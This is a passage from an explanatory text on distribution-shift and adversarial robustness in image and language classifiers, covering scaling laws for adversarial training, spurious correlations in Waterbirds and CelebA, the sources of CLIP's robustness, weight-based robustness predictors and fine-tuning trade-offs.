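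Fine-tuning can also greatly improve accuracy on the geometric patterns without adding parameters. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, half of which had a faint pattern laid over them, then tested it on ten easy classes with a denser and more opaque pattern. The standard ResNet-50 got 26% right and the fine-tuned one 87%, about the same as a DINOv2 model with more than three times as many parameters. Six people averaged 93%. The fine-tuned network did well on patterns with new shapes and spacings but much less well on new colours, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was a few points lower than the standard network's.

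### Adversarial training

Adversarial training goes further than adding a fixed set of altered pictures, because it creates new perturbations against the network as the network changes. In symbols, the trainer looks for parameters *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

where *x* is a training picture, *y* its label, *δ* a permitted perturbation and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The maximum inside the brackets is the adversary's problem of finding the perturbation that does the most damage. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep even this worst case small.

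The training program approximates the inner maximum with an attack, as testers do. In a common setup for CIFAR-10, the program works like this:

1. It starts with a random perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 8/255.
2. It calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and moves every value by 2/255 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, the program moves it back to the limit.
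4. After ten rounds of these moves, it adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture.

Many developers also include the unaltered picture in the loss, so that the network doesn't give up too much ordinary accuracy.

Adversarial training with the ten-round attack takes roughly nine times as much computation per picture as ordinary training. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as running the picture through the network three times, while a step with the attack takes about as much as running it through 27 times.

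Size should plausibly help more here than in ordinary training, because the network has to give the right answer throughout a small neighbourhood around each picture. The boundary between two classes therefore has to bend around all of these neighbourhoods. A small network may be able to separate the pictures themselves but not the neighbourhoods.

### A scaling law for robust accuracy

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how much model size helps under adversarial training. The study aimed to explain why robustness was still unsolved on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best classifiers get almost all of the photographs right, but the best robust accuracy at the time was only about 71%.

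They carried out 238 training runs. The networks for the scaling law were all WideResNets, a wider variant of the ResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make more, and trained each network on 5 million to 100 million of them. They also varied the quality of the generated pictures, which they measured with the FID, a standard score for how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones. An FID of 0 means no measurable difference, and their generators scored from 1.65 to 35.5.

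They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. A larger network reduces the first term of the loss, and more pictures reduce the second. *E* is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. For perfect pictures, the fitted values are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, *α* = 0.24 and *β* = 0.23.

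For imperfect images, *E* is multiplied by (1 + FID)^0.16 and *B* by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Poor images therefore leave a higher final loss, and adding more of them reduces the loss less.

The exponents are small, so progress is slow. Ten times as many parameters reduce the first term by about 42%, and ten times as many pictures reduce the second by about 41%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into robust accuracy. Putting the two formulas together for their best generator gives these predictions:

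| Parameters | Training pictures | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 million | 0.89 | 59% |
| 100 million | 10 million | 0.83 | 64% |
| 100 million | 100 million | 0.75 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 0.72 | 72% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.56 | 84% |

The first tenfold increase in parameters adds about 4 points of accuracy, and the second adds about 3. The tenfold increase in images adds nearly 6. The last two rows go beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The accuracies are for an attack that takes fairly little compute. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks that most researchers use for comparisons, usually gives accuracies about 1 point lower.

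Because the terms for network size and training data both add to the same loss, a developer can make up for a smaller network with more training pictures. When the pictures are good, the most efficient way to use more computation is to increase both at about the same rate. According to the formula, a network half the best size for a given compute budget needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

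Bartoldson and colleagues tested this against the previous record for this type of network, 70.7% under AutoAttack, set by a network with 267 million parameters. The formula implied that this network was too large for its training data. They used the same computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more pictures, and it reached 71.6%. So even with adversarial training, a larger network isn't necessarily more robust.

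Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, some of them repeated. Its robust accuracy was 73.7%, the highest published result at the time. This was 2.1 points higher than the 79-million-parameter network's, while its clean accuracy was only 0.6 points higher (93.7% against 93.1%). The gain in robust accuracy came from more parameters and more computation together.

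These experiments cover one family of networks on one small dataset. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite some evidence from larger images. In work by Singh and others on ImageNet, larger networks generally had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues report a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, corresponding to a loss of 0.48, if model size and data are unlimited and the training images are perfect (from a generator with an FID of 0). With their best actual generator, the same formulas give a ceiling of about 84%, so the quality of the images matters as well as the quantity.

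The exact figure is uncertain. A second formula, designed to handle very poor pictures better, has a final loss of 0.52 for perfect data, which converts to about 87%. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the trained networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting near the ceiling and matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data, compared with a little over 10²¹ to train their best network. They calculate that 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time would need about 3,000 years to do this much computation. The estimate assumes current training methods and network designs, and a better method could change it completely.

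One possible reason the ceiling is below 100% is that the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows. The limit of 8/255 is meant to keep a picture recognisable, but CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and small changes to many pixels can add up to a visible shape.

Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their research team and GPT-4, which can interpret pictures, try to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. The three people got about 64% right on average, roughly 25 percentage points less than on the same pictures before the attack.

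The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. In one example, a horse looks like a dog after the attack, so a classifier that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though its answer matches what the picture shows.

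If people got all the other attacked pictures right, their average over the whole test would be 90.5%. This is close to the ceiling from the formula, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. The attack searched for pictures that would fool the network, not people, so 90.5% does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. The number of invalid pictures also depends on which network the attack targets, and three team members are a very small sample.

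Excluding the benchmark's 727 invalid pictures raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The network remains well behind people, but some of its apparent failures were due to the invalid pictures.

### When larger models do worse on minority groups

Extra parameters usually help in adversarial training, but they can hurt when the training data contain spurious cues. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of spurious cues in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, measuring worst-group accuracy on two datasets.

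One of them was Waterbirds, a dataset of images in which birds cut out of photographs are pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the species. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the background is misleading.

The other dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task was to decide whether a person has blond hair. Few of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a cue, and blond men are the smallest group.

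A standard remedy for groups of unequal size is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a larger factor for smaller groups, so that all groups count equally in training. If one group has 50 examples and another has 5,000, each example in the small group counts 100 times as much.

Sagawa and colleagues trained reweighted models of many sizes. For CelebA, they varied the width of a 10-layer ResNet from 1 to 96 units. For Waterbirds, they used simpler models. A fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 turned each image into a list of numbers, and a random transformation turned that list into between 1 and 10,000 features. Training adjusted only one weight per feature.

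| Dataset and model | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, best of the models that fit every training example | 100% | 57.6% |
| CelebA, smallest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, large networks that fit every training example | 100% | Below 40% |

Average accuracy on test pictures, by contrast, improved with size. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore choose a large model, which does much worse on waterbirds pictured on land.

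Without reweighting, model size made little difference to accuracy on the worst group, which was around 56% on Waterbirds and below 50% on CelebA. With reweighting, the small models did well on this group, but the large ones still did badly.

### Memorising the exceptions

The large models fitted every minority example in training but failed on new examples from the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways a large model can fit all its training data. It can rely on the bird and memorise the pictures where the bird is hard to recognise, or it can rely on the background and memorise the pictures where the background is misleading. Only relying on the bird works for new pictures from the minority groups.

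Training tends to produce whichever rule requires less memorising. A simulation by Sagawa and colleagues shows how that can be a rule based on a spurious cue, such as an image's background. The cue matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples and is very easy to detect. The real feature is noisy, so a rule based on it alone would get about 84% right at best.

Roughly speaking, a model that relies on the real feature has to memorise the remaining 16%, or about 480 examples, while one that relies on the cue has to memorise only the 300 where the cue is wrong. In the simulation, large models used the cue, and their error on the worst group was about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

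If the cue matches the label in only half of the examples, a model that relies on it must memorise the other 1,500, and using the real feature requires less memorisation. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in this way, the large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. Large models also did better than small ones when the researchers replaced the cue with noise.

**Why training favours solutions that memorise little.** As with wrong labels, a model memorises a picture by putting weight on details unique to it. With enough features, the details of different pictures hardly overlap, so the model can memorise one without affecting its answers on the others. But each memorised picture adds to the total size of the weights. Among solutions that fit the data with a given margin, training this kind of model leads towards the one with the smallest weights, which therefore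 memorises little.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one real feature, one spurious cue and many noise features. When the cue is reliable enough, the real feature is noisy, and there are enough noise features, the model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong on new data. Without the noise features, a reweighted model can have a worst-group error below one quarter. The proof assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, but they saw the same pattern in experiments with much milder imbalances.

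A small model cannot fit every example, so reweighting can change which errors it makes. Errors on minority examples count more, which pushes the model to rely less on the background and more on the bird. A large model can bring the loss on every example close to zero, and then the weights hardly matter. For linear models that can fit all the data, training reaches the same solution with or without the weights. This agrees with the Waterbirds results, where the large models had almost the same worst-group accuracy with and without reweighting.

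### Throwing away data to help the worst group

This explanation suggests that removing most of the majority examples should make a large model rely less on the background, since it uses the background to avoid memorising them. In this remedy, called subsampling, the developer randomly discards pictures from every larger group until all groups are the same size as the smallest, and then trains the model in the ordinary way.

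Subsampling left only 4.6% of the training pictures for Waterbirds and 3.4% for CelebA, but larger models now did better than smaller ones, both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample got 84.9% of the worst group right, compared with 74.4% for the best reweighted small network. Their average accuracies were almost the same, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

Subsampling to protect the worst group lowers average accuracy. A large CelebA network trained on all the data without reweighting averaged 95.4%, which was 6.5 points higher than with subsampling. Subsampling also requires the developer to label every training picture with its group and to know which cue is spurious, so it can't be used for a cue nobody has noticed. For raccoons beside a stream, for example, biologists could keep only as many stream pictures as they have raccoon pictures from elsewhere.

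The evidence is also limited, because the Waterbirds models were not deep networks trained from start to finish and the CelebA network had only 10 layers. The experiments show that size can hurt the worst group under these conditions, but not how often this happens with the much larger pretrained networks that developers often start from today.

### Larger standard classifiers on several shifts

More recent experiments with full-sized networks found that size often made no difference. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared two ways of training a classifier. A standard classifier learns to predict the label from the picture. A generative classifier learns what the pictures in each class look like, then chooses the class in which a new picture would be most probable.

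The generative classifiers did better under distribution shift on all five datasets in the study. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. But the generative image models had 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, so the difference in size could also explain the results.

Li and colleagues checked this by enlarging the standard classifier from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152. They tried several learning rates and penalties on large weights at each size, and trained all the networks from scratch.

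| Dataset | Effect of enlarging the standard classifier |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | No improvement |
| Camelyon17 (tumour images from a new hospital) | No improvement |
| FMoW (satellite images from later years) | Improvement from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, none after that |

Unlike Sagawa and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no clear harm from increasing model size. This makes sense for Waterbirds, because they did not reweight the groups. Without reweighting, even the small models rely on the background, so increasing model size can do little further harm.

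Li and colleagues conclude that size does not explain the advantage of generative classifiers. Their evidence from images is a little weaker than this suggests, because a ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters, far fewer than the generative model. Their text comparison is more convincing because it uses two networks with the same design and number of parameters. Both were trained on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be labelled as toxic or not. The standard network classified 35.7% of the worst group correctly and the generative one 61.4%, so changing the training objective made a difference of more than 25 points. However, the generative network's average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 91.4%.

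The larger generative classifiers did better on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data for FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, however, a smaller model had clearly higher OOD accuracy than one 5.5 times its size. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a limited dataset.

### What decides the direction of the effect

Extra parameters make it easier to reduce the training loss. Whether they also improve robustness depends on how the model reduces that loss.

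The effect of model size on robustness can depend on whether training includes the failure that the test measures. Adversarial training penalises the network for errors on perturbed pictures, so a larger network can use its parameters to avoid those errors. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so a larger network may become more robust, but mainly as a side effect of learning the task better.

In the scaling-law experiments, the networks saw almost every generated picture only once, so memorising its details was of little use. In the Waterbirds experiments, the reweighted models trained on the same few thousand pictures until they fitted them all, so memorising could satisfy the training objective. This difference probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies, though no experiment here varied it directly.

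Developers can also discourage memorising with a strong penalty on large weights. When Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty strong enough to prevent reweighted models from fitting every example, the large models did much better on the worst group. Larger models then seemed at least as good as smaller ones on Waterbirds, but a small network was still the best on CelebA.

Increasing model size can help on one dataset and hurt on another, depending on how common and how reliable the spurious cue is. In the simulation, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority group was large and the cue was easier to read than the real feature. With balanced groups or a weak cue, larger models did better.

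The network with 79 million parameters beat one more than three times as large because it trained on more pictures. In the scaling law, extra parameters reduce only one of the three terms. Once that term is small, a developer gains more from additional or better training pictures than from a larger network.

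## Training data and weight structure as predictors of robustness

In the 2020 testbed, training on more images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it, and even very large datasets raised effective robustness by only a point or two. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images paired with text, achieved a much bigger gain in 2021. Researchers have disagreed since then about what caused the gain and how much of it was real.

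### How CLIP works

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. In each training step, a program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and calculates the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between picture *i* and caption *j* for every combination. The model's probability that caption *j* belongs to picture *i* is

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/*τ*)

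where *τ* here is a number that sets how much differences in similarity count. Training raises the probability of the true caption for each picture, and of the true picture for each caption. This is a contrastive loss, because it contrasts matching pairs with mismatched ones.

A biologist can use CLIP to tell raccoons from deer by writing a caption for each species, such as "a photo of a raccoon", and choosing the species whose caption is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot use because CLIP needs no further training for the task.

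CLIP surprised researchers by losing so little accuracy on new test sets. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reported that CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under seven natural distribution shifts by up to 75%.

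The gain in effective robustness, *ρ*, is also large. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models gets 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. On the line from Andreassen and colleagues, an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get 50.4% on ImageNetV2, so the CLIP model's *ρ* is about 5.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes.

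The original paper suggested an explanation. A zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet, so it should not be able to exploit spurious cues that hold only there. (Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet does reduce its effective robustness, as the next section describes.)

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's robustness advantage over standard models was generally limited to natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, which is one such shift, CLIP improved effective robustness but not relative robustness, so it did not classify more of the images correctly than the standard models.

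### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so comparing finished models could not show which difference mattered. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared more than 200 image models and called a model robust if it was accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under distribution shift. Only three models met this standard on natural shifts, and none met it on artificial ones. All three had contrastive training on images and text, at least 400 million training examples, a large network and long training. These four properties always occurred together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of the data.

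Fang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness by experiment. They left out the network's size and design because OpenAI's tests had found that neither affected it, which left five candidates.

Fang et al. ruled out the number of training images because Taori et al. and Miller et al. had already found that it did not change effective robustness.

To test how training with captions affects robustness, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures come from Flickr, so the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. In 94% of cases, this text included the class name.

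They then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the class labels, using the same pictures and the same image network. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most of the shifted tests, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The CLIP model trained on captions got 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, close to the 23.0% that the line from Andreassen and colleagues predicts for ImageNetV2.

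Because half a million captions might be too few for a network to learn much about language, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text network, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also tried the opposite, keeping the web pictures and removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures; CLIP models trained on it have some effective robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class.

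| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then class names found in the text | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, so a model can get this benefit from the pictures without learning from full captions.

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the user words the caption for each class at test time. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variants, including some padded with random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing random answers into the model's output would have had the same effect.

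**The contrastive loss.** Several other methods train networks on images alone, using contrastive or similar losses. Models trained this way on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining candidate was the training distribution, meaning the kinds of pictures in the training data and how common each kind is. Switching from ImageNet to YFCC also raised effective robustness, which is stronger evidence than elimination alone. On this account, captions helped CLIP mainly by making it easy to collect varied pictures, since nobody had to label them. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity on its own.

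Most of the models in these experiments were also much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out that trends among weak models may not hold for strong ones. They built a dataset with only 100 classes, on which models can reach high accuracy even with modest training sets. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million of its images was about as accurate under distribution shift as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million.

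This supports the conclusion that neither captions nor an enormous dataset is essential. But Feuer and colleagues also found that network design, model size, image resolution and the choice of classes can matter a lot. Their main measure is average accuracy on the shifted tests, which rises with ID accuracy. Their result for model size therefore does not contradict OpenAI's finding about effective robustness.

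### Which test counts as familiar

Shi and colleagues object that ImageNet is the wrong reference for a model trained on web pictures. Suppose biologists train one classifier on pictures from their old cameras and another on hikers' photographs, then test both in a new forest. The second classifier wasn't trained on pictures from the old cameras either. If it does badly on them, its expected score in the new forest will also be low, and it may look robust just by beating that score.

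Shi and colleagues demonstrated the problem by comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly had higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was a test set of YFCC images.

Their solution is to use both references. If *x* is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and *y* its accuracy on a test set drawn from the web data, the expected accuracy on the shifted test is

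β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*ₓ · logit(*x*) + *w*ᵧ · logit(*y*) + *b*)

On the logit scale, this is a plane instead of a line. To fit the plane, they trained models on ImageNet, on web data and on mixtures of the two. They made the second test set by searching the captions of web pictures for class names, because the pictures have no class labels.

The study used YFCC and LAION, an open collection of captioned web pictures. The fit improved most with LAION. With ImageNet as the only reference, the baseline explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions, and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches. With both ImageNet and LAION as references, it explained 98% and 94%, respectively.

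| Models | Average *ρ*, ImageNet as the only reference | Average *ρ*, both references |
|---|---|---|
| 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 14 CLIP models trained on LAION | 6.0 points | 0.0 points |
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.6 points | 1.3 points |

Some of the reduction in the first two rows is expected, because Shi and colleagues included those models when they fitted the plane. The last row is better evidence, because they did not include models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. OpenCLIP's advantage nearly disappears on average, though it still has a *ρ* of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

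The method requires test pictures from every model's training distribution, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private. It also assumes that the two reference tests resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted test.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Fang and colleagues. Both studies find that the training data largely determine accuracy on the shifted tests. Fang and colleagues count the accuracy gained from the data as robustness, while Shi and colleagues subtract it because it also shows up as higher accuracy on web pictures. That gain is useful to someone choosing a model to label sketches, whichever definition is used, but the baseline with both references is the fairer test of whether CLIP has a better way of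 learning.

### Sketches in the training data

A simpler explanation for CLIP's accuracy on sketches would be that its training data included sketches like those in the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near duplicates, but only 35% of those least similar to its training data.

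The researchers tested whether training pictures similar to the test sketches explained CLIP's result by removing those pictures and training CLIP again. They combined about 200 million LAION pictures with ImageNet. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch. The remaining training set was no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

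Removing 8.3 million training pictures that closely resembled the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would get about 14%. Close similarity between training and test pictures therefore accounts for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out a gap in their own experiment. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left in sketches of other animals and objects, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general.

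Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed this gap by removing whole styles. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION. Natural pictures were mostly photographs, and renditions included sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. At least 6.4% of the training pictures that remained in the 2023 experiment were renditions.

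They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the classifier had marked as natural. The classifier's threshold was strict enough that about 98% of such decisions were correct. For comparison, they also trained CLIP on datasets of the same size that included renditions.

| Training set of 57 million pictures | Accuracy on natural test sets | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
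| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from the training data almost halved accuracy on renditions but hardly changed accuracy on natural pictures. Some test sets contained pictures in the wrong style. With those removed, accuracy on renditions was 17.8% for the model trained only on natural pictures and 39.6% for the one trained on the random sample. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more natural pictures did not make up for the missing renditions.

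Natural pictures still helped somewhat with renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models trained on more natural pictures needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

These results mean that whether a test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-Sketch is OOD for a network trained on ImageNet, which contains very few sketches, but it tests a familiar style for a CLIP model trained on millions of renditions. Calling both scores OOD accuracy makes CLIP look better at handling new styles than it is.

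Missing styles do not explain the whole advantage. On the natural test sets, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, CLIP had about the same effective robustness whether or not its training data contained renditions. The choice of reference may explain much of the rest. For the LAION models that Shi and colleagues trained, using both references reduced average *ρ* from 1.4 points to zero on ImageNetV2, and from 4.2 to 1.8 on ObjectNet.

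### Predicting robustness from the weights

Training data are often secret, and a developer may have no pictures from the place where a model will be used. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (October 2026), Bae, Yoo and colleagues tried to predict robustness from only a model's weights, which most developers of open models publish. The study covers 116 models of images, text, speech, proteins, DNA and other data.

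A layer's weights form a matrix *W*, which stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The amounts of stretching are the singular values *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Stable rank measures how evenly the matrix spreads its stretching over these directions:

stable rank = (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …) / *σ*₁²

If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 103/100 = 1.03, because one direction dominates. If they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, it is 100/25 = 4.

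Bae and colleagues prove, under six assumptions, that a model loses more accuracy under shift when its internal features have a higher stable rank. The idea is that such a model relies on many weak directions, which a shift can easily disturb. But the theorem is about features the network computes from data, while the study predicts from weights, and the link between the two varies. A higher average stable rank went with a larger loss of accuracy in BERT-type text models, which learn by filling in missing words, but with a smaller loss in protein models trained in a similar way.

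They therefore sorted the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method, dividing some further by type of data. For each group, they chose one statistic of the weights, such as average stable rank or the variation in weight size between layers, and measured how well it ranked the models by their drop in accuracy. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect ranking, and the averages use absolute values.

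| Grouping and predictor | Average strength of correlation |
|---|---|
| All 116 models together, best single statistic | 0.245 |
| By training method, best statistic for each group | 0.478 |
| By architecture, best statistic for each group | 0.745 |
| By architecture and training method, chosen statistic | 0.824 |
| By architecture and training method, parameter count | 0.686 |

The weight statistics appear to predict the accuracy drop clearly better than parameter count does, but the comparison favours them because Bae and colleagues chose the statistic for each group using the same drops it was meant to predict. They made no such choice for parameter count. The groups also contain only 5 to 16 models. With five models and ten statistics that are unrelated to the drop and to each other, the chance that at least one has a correlation of 0.8 or stronger with the drop is about 76%. Real weight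 statistics are related to each other, which lowers this chance, but it is still considerable.

The reported correlations are medians over repeated calculations that each leave out one model. This checks that no single model is responsible for the result, but it does not correct for the choice of statistic. Bae and colleagues also excluded several models from the groups because they did not fit the pattern, which makes the remaining correlations look stronger.

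Using average stable rank in every group avoids the problem of choosing a statistic, but its average correlation of about 0.72 is only slightly better than the 0.69 for parameter count.

They also made predictions before testing new models. For 11 models of brain recordings, the chosen statistic had a correlation of 0.82 with the drop. Two further predictions, for protein and DNA models, were in the right direction, but each compared only two models and so had a 50% chance of being right by luck. The method also rated the larger protein model as fragile, but that model lost the least accuracy in its comparison set.

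**Where parameter count did as well.** In six of the 15 groups, size ranked the models at least as well as the chosen statistic:

| Group | Models | Chosen statistic | Parameter count | Larger models lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type image models | 6 | 0.750 | 0.865 | Less accuracy |
| Vision transformers trained on class labels | 7 | 0.714 | 0.950 | Less accuracy |
| Convolutional image networks | 7 | 0.829 | 0.918 | Less accuracy |
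| Mamba language models | 5 | 0.800 | 1.000 | More accuracy |
| Mamba-2 language models | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | More accuracy |
| RWKV language models | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | More accuracy |

Bae and colleagues count the first two groups as wins for their statistic because size correlated with the drop in the opposite direction from the one they had specified. But a correlation of −0.95 is as useful as one of +0.95 to someone choosing a model.

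Larger models lost less accuracy in all five groups of image models, including the two not in the table. But the shifted test for all five was ImageNet with heavy artificial noise, so this isn't direct evidence about natural shifts. The three groups of language models in the table were tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. If every model in a group scores near chance on such a test, the one with the highest score on familiar data will show the largest drop. That could be why the larger language models look less robust.

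The study predicts the drop in accuracy from familiar (ID) data to shifted data, which is a poor target because it is based on one shift for each group and isn't corrected for ID accuracy. The same weakness affects the study's attempt to make models more robust, in which simplifying the internal features of 22 language models reduced the drop by 24% while keeping 87.5% of their ID accuracy.

Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on ID data and 50% on shifted data, a drop of 30 points. With those changes, its ID accuracy falls to 70% and the drop shrinks to 22.8 points, but its accuracy on shifted data also falls, to 47.2%. At these rates, accuracy on shifted data improves only if the model was originally losing more than about half of its ID accuracy under the shift.

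## What it costs to fit one kind of data best

Pretraining on varied data can raise a model's OOD accuracy, but most developers then fine-tune the model for their own task, which can undo part of the gain. This is a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Adversarial training, which helps a model resist an adversary, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. This second trade-off, between ordinary and robust accuracy, can arise even if all the data come from one source.

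### How fine-tuning distorts features

Most layers of a pretrained image network turn a picture into features, a list of numbers that describe it. The last layer, called the head, turns the features into an answer. A developer with a new task usually attaches a new head with random weights. The developer can then train only this head, leaving the features unchanged, or adjust every layer, which is called full fine-tuning.

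*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on ten distribution shifts. It also tested a two-stage method that trains the head first and then all the layers.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
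| Head first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Compared with training only the head, full fine-tuning gained 2.2 percentage points of accuracy on familiar data but lost 6.9 on new data. The loss was largest for networks fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. They got 55.5% right after full fine-tuning and 79.7% with only the head trained.

A tiny linear network shows how this can happen. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the right answer is their sum. The network computes one feature and multiplies it by the head's weight *v*:

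output = *v* · (*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)

Pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and the new head starts at *v* = 0. In all the fine-tuning examples, *x*₂ is 0.

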